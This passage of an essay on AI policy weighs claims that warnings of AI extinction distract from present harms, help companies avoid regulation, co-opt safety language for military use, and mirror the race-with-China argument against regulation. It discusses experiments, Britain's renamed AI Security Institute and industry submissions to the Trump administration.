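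Activists have more reason to worry about an older case. On August 5 an appeals court upheld the convictions of four people connected with Black political organisations for conspiring to act as Russian agents, according to The Militant's *US court upholds 'Foreign Agents Registration' law conviction* (2026). They received three years' probation. The charges came under section 951, not the law named in the headline. Prosecutors could not have relied on the activists' opinions alone, and had to present evidence that a man in Moscow had paid for and directed some of the activists' work. But the FBI had raided homes and offices before any trial, and the jury acquitted the main defendants of actually being Russian agents.

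## Whether talk of extinction serves those in power

Trump said that people who warn of extinction are holding back American AI. Many critics of AI companies believe instead that these warnings help the companies and the governments that work with them. They argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, and that "safety" has become an empty word that makes it easier to bring AI into military use. A related argument is that, in the race with China, national survival becomes a reason not to regulate AI.

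Some critics claim that companies or officials talk about extinction because it benefits them. To show this, they need evidence of intent, such as internal documents or a habit of raising the danger only when it is convenient. Others claim that the talk has certain effects, whatever the speakers intended. To show that, they need to compare what happened with what would probably have happened without the talk. Neither kind of claim settles whether AI could cause extinction, since a company can repeat a true warning for selfish reasons.

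### Distraction from present harms

In July 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that making extinction a global priority could distract regulators, researchers and the public from more pressing risks. The first they named was mass surveillance. Governments pass only so many laws a year, they wrote, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. Remedies for different risks can also conflict. Restricting the open release of AI models might stop a dangerous system from spreading, but it might also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

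The argument has four premises:

1. Warnings of extinction attract attention from the public, journalists and legislators.
2. Much of that attention would otherwise have gone to harms that AI is already causing, such as surveillance and discrimination.
3. With more attention, governments would have done more about those harms.
4. The risk of extinction is too small to justify the loss.

If all four premises are true, the warnings do more harm than good. This is a claim about their effect. The second premise is the weakest, because the warnings might draw attention from subjects unrelated to AI, or concern about one danger of AI might make people more alert to the others.

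Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the second premise on individuals. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all but 1,500 of them American. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the tone the same across groups, the researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are, or how serious they would be.

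Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their ratings of its capability to cause present harms did not fall, and in the first experiment they rose by 0.18 points. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which favours the distraction argument. But this result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Even people who had just read about extinction thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

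This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses, but it is weaker evidence about politics. A participant could rate every danger highly, but a legislature that spends a month on one bill can't spend that month on another. The experiments also measured the effect of one short reading, not of years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, concludes that the findings count against the idea that individuals are distracted, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

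There is less evidence on institutions, but it mostly points the same way. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The paper also cites data suggesting that Google searches about AI ethics held steady or grew after extinction became front-page news, and that organisations working on present harms kept their funding. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. None of this evidence shows what governments would have done without the warnings about extinction.

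The EU's AI Act offers one test of whether talk of extinction distracts lawmakers from surveillance. Adopted in 2024, after a year of prominent warnings about extinction, it still bans companies from building facial recognition databases by scraping photographs from the internet. It also restricts live facial recognition by the police, though with exceptions that many civil liberties groups thought too wide. Anyone who claims that the distraction was large should be able to name a bill, a grant or an investigation that it displaced. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that fear of a future AI pushes aside questions about data ownership and concentrated power, and cites a series of alarming headlines. The headlines show that extinction gets a lot of coverage, but they don't show what that coverage replaced.

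### An argument that relied on the AI of 2025

Some versions of the argument rely heavily on the fourth premise, which depends on how dangerous AI is. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that talk of extinction mainly distracts people from surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from data on people's behaviour. He also worries about the concentration of computing power in a few companies. He treats extinction as a distraction rather than a competing concern because he thinks there is no evidence for it. In November 2025 he wrote that AI progress still followed a smooth curve with no sign of acceleration, that human researchers had come up with every major advance in how models are built, and that ever larger spending was buying smaller gains.

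AI progress has since accelerated. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its models predict unseen text. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was already speeding up one company's research. These findings do not show that AI can improve itself without people, still less that it will escape their control, but El Louadi can no longer cite a lack of acceleration as a reason to dismiss the possibility.

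His evidence was weak even in 2025. He calculated the smooth curve from the growth in computing power and a standard formula, instead of plotting the models' actual losses, so it would have looked smooth however the models performed. To show diminishing returns, he used annual gains on a well-known test, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but gains on any test shrink as scores approach 100%. His worry about a few companies' power doesn't depend on this evidence, and would be just as reasonable if AI were also very dangerous.

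### Do the companies mean to distract?

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophe to make present harms look small and to present themselves as the only people who can control the technology. He was writing for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making. In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new models, but none of them observed it. That September, Ursula von der Leyen quoted the statement on extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up.

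Kayser-Bril contrasts this with the strategy of American cigarette companies, whose executives met in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. Lawsuits forced those companies to release internal documents, so historians can show what the companies intended. Kayser-Bril cites nothing similar from AI companies. He thinks a secret plan is unlikely, and that executives more probably noticed the story's power and used it.

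Musk is his best example, because he registered a new AI company, xAI, in the same month that he called for the moratorium. Altman is a weaker example, because he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in a blog post of February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI and years before the EU proposed the AI Act. He did not invent the warning to escape regulation, though he may have found it useful later.

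People in the industry also make the distraction argument. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the July 2023 article, is a vice president at Google. Nick Clegg made a similar case when he was president of global affairs at Meta. If a commercial interest were enough to discredit a claim, it would discredit their claims as well as Altman's.

Many people who fear extinction reply that they want to slow or restrain the companies. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare manifestos from three sides of the debate and find that the one from MIRI calls for an international effort to halt AI development or regulate it strictly. No company trying to avoid regulation would choose that programme. However, a company can repeat the warning without endorsing the programme. The Center for AI Safety's statement did not call for any particular law, so executives could sign it while committing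 themselves to very little.

Advocates can also point to their own opposition to surveillance. Anthropic gave up its Pentagon business partly over mass surveillance of Americans, and Cremer and Kemp attacked the panopticon from inside the field of existential risk. No survey appears to have measured how common such views are among people who fear extinction, but they are not universal, since Bostrom was willing to consider watching everyone. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of danger and the connections between them. Surveillance is one such connection, since a government that used AI to watch everyone could become much harder to remove.

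### Co-option of safety language

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken words from safety engineering and changed their meaning, and that this makes it easier for armed forces to adopt unreliable systems.

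Safety engineers judge a dangerous system against a limit set in advance. Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on nuclear power, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought experts should measure the risks and democratic institutions should decide which to accept. The strictest level of one modern standard allows a protective system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. The makers have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting.

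AI developers use the terms "safety case" and "red-teaming" more loosely. Some propose using safety cases to argue that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but don't say how unlikely a catastrophe has to be. In computer security, "red-teaming" means staging an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond, but in AI it has come to mean trying to get harmful answers out of a model.

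As an argument about talk of extinction, the complaint runs as follows:

1. Established standards require evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use.
2. AI companies and safety organisations use the same terms for general tests that provide no such evidence.
3. Military officials accept the general tests in place of the established ones.
4. They do so partly because of talk about extinction and a race with China.

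If these premises hold, talk of extinction helps to put unsafe AI into weapons and other critical systems. The first two premises are well supported, although general tests have their uses. A public chatbot has no single purpose, and a government may reasonably want to know whether it could help somebody make a pathogen. But the answer doesn't show that the same model can safely pick out targets. For the third premise, Khlaaf and Myers West cite a Pentagon task force on generative AI that tested general capabilities and was then replaced by a unit for rapid experimentation. However, they also quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who did not recommend commercial models for operational use, so not every official was persuaded.

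The fourth premise is the weakest, because fear of extinction and fear of China often lead to opposite policies. Hegseth wanted the armed forces to adopt AI quickly despite the concerns of people who fear extinction. Amodei doubted that Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which is the kind of judgement about a particular use that Khlaaf and Myers West want. Anthropic's record also partly supports their argument, since a company known for its concern about safety still supplied the Pentagon with AI.

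Khlaaf and Myers West allow that the weakening of standards may be inadvertent, so their main claim is about effects, not intent. The best evidence for it would be a military system that officials approved because of general tests but that would have failed an established standard. To connect the approval with talk of extinction, there would also have to be evidence that the officials gave the risk of extinction as a reason for it.

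### The renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month it hosted an international summit that emphasised existential risk. On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

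Several details fit the idea of co-option. The institute was to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The AI Now Institute, in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, took this as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government announced the new name together with an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for economic growth. The government also said the renamed institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*.

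Officials presented the change as only a change of name. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said in ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established* that it had focused on security from the start. Both men had reasons to play down the change, but the institute's later work partly supports their claims. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control.

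British officials dropped the reassuring word "safety" from the institute's name but kept at least some of its work, the opposite of what one would expect if they had co-opted the language of safety. Crime and national security, rather than extinction, took priority over bias, a loss that matters to people who worry about present harms. The case is therefore better evidence that security can crowd out other concerns than that warnings of extinction do. Comparing the institute's spending and publications before and after the change would be a stronger test than looking at its name. The US Commerce Department also dropped "safety" from the name of the American equivalent in June 2025, renaming it CAISI.

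People who fear extinction can accept much of what Khlaaf and Myers West say. If someone misuses a warning about AI, that is a reason to distrust them, but the warning may still be true. Many who fear extinction also want firm limits. MIRI's draft treaty contains several, although they apply to computing power rather than to deaths or failures. Cremer and Kemp think the people who bear a risk should help decide whether to take it, which is close to Starr's view.

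### The race as a reason not to regulate

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines the "Regulation Sacrifice", his name for the argument that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race and can restore them once it has won. Some of his evidence comes from what AI companies told the Trump administration in early 2025, when it asked for advice on its AI Action Plan.

OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state AI laws could harm America's competitiveness and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to AI's risks. Amazon wrote that "technological dynamism and open markets" best served national security. Anthropic also supported keeping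 America's lead, but it invited scrutiny by asking the government to develop the ability to "rapidly assess any powerful AI system".

These submissions are good evidence of what the companies wanted, but weaker evidence of their beliefs. Trump had already said that the plan was meant to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", so anyone seeking a favour from the government had a reason to use its language.

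Abiri finds three premises in the argument:

1. A period of fast, lightly regulated development gives a country a lead that its rivals can't quickly close.
2. Regulation slows companies enough to cost the country that lead.
3. Being ahead makes the country safer, even after counting the dangers of systems built in haste.

He rejects all three premises. Against the first, he cites a popular chatbot ranking in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% to 1.7% between January 2024 and February 2025. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still only months behind. Supporters of the race can reply that a few months may be decisive once AI does most AI research, which is roughly Aschenbrenner's view. The first premise could become true even if it has been false so far.

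Abiri is less convincing on the second point. He shows that well-designed rules can save time, as when a British scheme for testing financial products under supervision cut the average wait for authorisation by 40%. But he also reports that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months to show that China regulates AI too. If a lead lasts only months, a six-month delay is a serious setback.

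The third premise is the weakest because it assumes that being ahead protects the country more than rushing endangers it. A company that neglects security makes its models easier for the rival to steal. If nobody can control a system, the country that built it is in as much danger as any other.

The race argument borrows the form of the argument about extinction and reaches the opposite policy:

| | Warning of extinction | Race argument |
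|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | The survival of humanity | The survival of the nation or the free world |
| Why there is no second chance | Nobody could regain control of a hostile superintelligence | Nobody could catch up with the country that built one first |
| What must give way | Companies' freedom to build more powerful AI | Rules that slow companies down |
| What to do now | Slow down or stop until AI is safe | Speed up until the lead is secure |

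In the arguments about extinction and Chinese dominance, the loss is so large and permanent that the usual weighing of benefits and harms seems out of place. Richards and colleagues compared fear of extinction with Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss makes even a tiny probability seem decisive. Their objection also applies to the argument about China, although they did not raise it there. A senator who would reject a ban on large training runs for that reason should be equally wary of scrapping safety rules because China might one day dominate the world. Both decisions require estimates of how likely the disaster is and how much the measure would reduce the risk.

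Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found military competition and catastrophe in different passages of official texts, but industry leaders sometimes combine them. In 2023 Amodei told Congress that AI could pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years, and argued that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. On this view, AI is dangerous, so responsible people must build it first. This argument for racing uses the content of the warning as well as its form. Abiri replies that being first achieves little if the model then leaks, as Meta's first LLaMA model did in March 2023. He also warns that advanced AI "offers no second chances", and gives this as a reason to regulate it before release.

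Most people who campaign against extinction, including Yudkowsky and Futerman, oppose the race argument, so they can fairly say they aren't responsible for how others use their warnings. People who issue the warning while taking part in the race, such as Amodei and Altman, can't use that defence. They need to show that their taking part makes the outcome safer, and being sincere is not enough to show that.

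Abiri says that companies deliberately amplify fear of China to avoid regulation. At least one document provides some evidence of this motive. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included a prepared answer that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The notes show that a large technology company was ready to use China as an argument against regulation years before ChatGPT, without relying on talk of extinction.

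The effect of the race argument is easier to trace than its motive, because officials openly use it to oppose regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China, but it did not become law. National survival can also be a reason for control. The Trump administration had promised to free AI companies from burdensome rules, but it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds.
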